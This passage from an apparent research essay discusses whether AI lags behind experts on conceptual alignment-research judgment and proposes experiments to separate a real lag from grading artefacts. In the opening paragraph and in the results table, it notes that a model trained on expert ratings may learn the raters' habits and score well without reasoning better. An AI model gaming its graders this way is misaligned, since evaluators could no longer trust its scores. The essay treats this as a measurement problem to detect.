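Developers may also find ways to create the missing feedback, such as training models on experts' ratings of arguments or having a second model grade new critiques, as Cooper and colleagues already do for testing. Cooper and colleagues hope that better measurement will help developers improve these skills selectively. If it does, the lag could shrink quickly. But a model trained on such ratings may also learn the raters' habits, which would make it harder to tell how much of a rise in LMCA scores came from better reasoning.

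A forecaster who accepts the reply need not add a further delay to every forecast. If AI scores poorly at rating arguments because developers could not train on such work, a forecast based on those scores already includes the delay so far, and adding it again would count it twice. A forecaster who has only a prior, and no scores to work from, should include the delay once.

### Telling a real lag from an artefact

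We can't separate the two explanations using the 2025 and 2026 results, because the conceptual tests differ from the empirical ones in length, difficulty and scoring as well as in the kind of work they test. A useful experiment would change one of these at a time.

Grading the same work in two ways would show the effect of scoring. METR has already found that agents do much worse when graders judge their software as a whole than when a program tests it. The tests may miss real faults, or the graders may be too strict. To find out, researchers could have the same graders judge human work that also passed the tests. If the pass rate fell from 60 to 30 percent for AI but from 80 to 70 percent for people, AI's much larger fall would suggest real weaknesses that the program did not catch, since strict grading alone should affect both groups. If both groups fell by about the same amount, the lower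 scores would be little evidence of a problem specific to AI.

Questions that are hard to judge now but will have an answer later would test how accurate the graders are. Experts and models could both say what an unfinished set of experiments implies about a theory, and other experts could grade their answers before the remaining results arrive. If the models' conclusions receive lower grades but prove as accurate as the experts', part of the apparent lag is an artefact of grading. If the lower-graded conclusions are also less accurate, the lag is real for that kind of question. The successful proofs of open conjectures are a related test, since a checker determines whether they are correct, but people had already posed those questions.

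Training experiments could test the reply directly. A developer could take two copies of a model, train one on checkable reasoning and the other on arguments that experts have rated, and then have new experts judge both on unfamiliar conceptual problems. The results would have different implications for the gap:

| Result on the new conceptual problems | What it suggests about the lag |
|---|---|
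| Both copies improve about equally | Checkable training carries over, so the gap may be short |
| Only the copy trained on rated arguments improves | Missing feedback causes a real lag, which developers can reduce |
| Neither copy improves much | The lag is real and has some other cause, or the training was too limited |
| LMCA scores improve but the new experts see no difference | The model learned to predict the original ratings |

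Such an experiment would need new graders, new topics and unfamiliar writing styles. Otherwise an improvement could come from learning what the original graders liked.

If the tests stay comparable, the trend in scores can also help distinguish a constant delay from a widening gap. A roughly constant delay would be more likely if models improve at judgment tasks about as fast as at matched checkable tasks but start from a lower level. If researchers correct for noise and saturation and still don't find the acceleration on judgment tasks that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics, the case for a widening gap will be much stronger.

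### Making the two dates comparable

The most useful correction is to build matched pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair should take people about the same time, require similar background knowledge and leave a similar amount for the solver to work out, but differ in whether the answer can be checked. For alignment, researchers could use the half-finished projects that Bowkis and colleagues proposed as tests. For each project, they could ask an agent what the next experiment will find, which can be checked against the project's records, and what that finding would imply about whether the system is safe, which experts have to judge. If AI does much worse than people only on the second question, the difference is unlikely to come from the topic or the length of the task.

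Both kinds of task also need human baselines from comparable people. METR times professionals on software tasks, while LMCA compares models with a few specialists in conceptual research. According to Faisal, most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates, and the set has few judgment tasks. Even within software, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the estimated doubling time. If the same group attempted both tasks in each pair, errors from the choice of people would be more likely to cancel when a forecaster subtracts one date from the other.

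Blind comparisons can solve part of the noise problem. Researchers could show a grader an AI answer and an expert's answer and ask which is better. Suppose the grader picks the truly better answer 75 percent of the time. If the AI's answer is truly better in a share *w* of the pairs, the AI wins in a share

0.75*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*) = 0.25 + 0.5*w*.

When the AI and the experts are equally good overall, *w* is 0.5 and the AI wins half the comparisons, as it would with a perfect grader. Random errors therefore do not move the point at which AI matches experts. However, they make a weaker AI look closer to expert level than it is. For example, a true share of 30 percent appears as 40 percent, so forecasters should correct the earlier points before extending a trend. A grader who prefers fluent writing would still shift the result in AI's favour.

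Forecasters could also publish predictions about judgment tasks, as Cotra did for software horizons. For example, they could predict what share of AI-designed evaluations METR's researchers would be willing to use at the end of 2027. They would have to specify beforehand how many designs would be graded, who would grade them and what "willing to use" means. Graders can become stricter as AI improves, so METR could mix some of the 2026 designs in with the new ones without labelling them. If the old designs received lower grades than before, the graders would have become stricter.

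Until such results exist, forecasters can at least publish the gap under several proxies and say how they chose each one. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons with plots that show whether task length predicts difficulty for AI. For the gap, a forecaster could give one estimate from benchmark horizons, another from company records and a third from matched judgment tasks. They could also apply the same update to the conceptual date whenever the empirical date changes. If the estimates ranged from minus one year to plus three, as in the worked example, reporting only their average of one year would hide the disagreement that matters most to anyone planning to rely on AI for alignment research.
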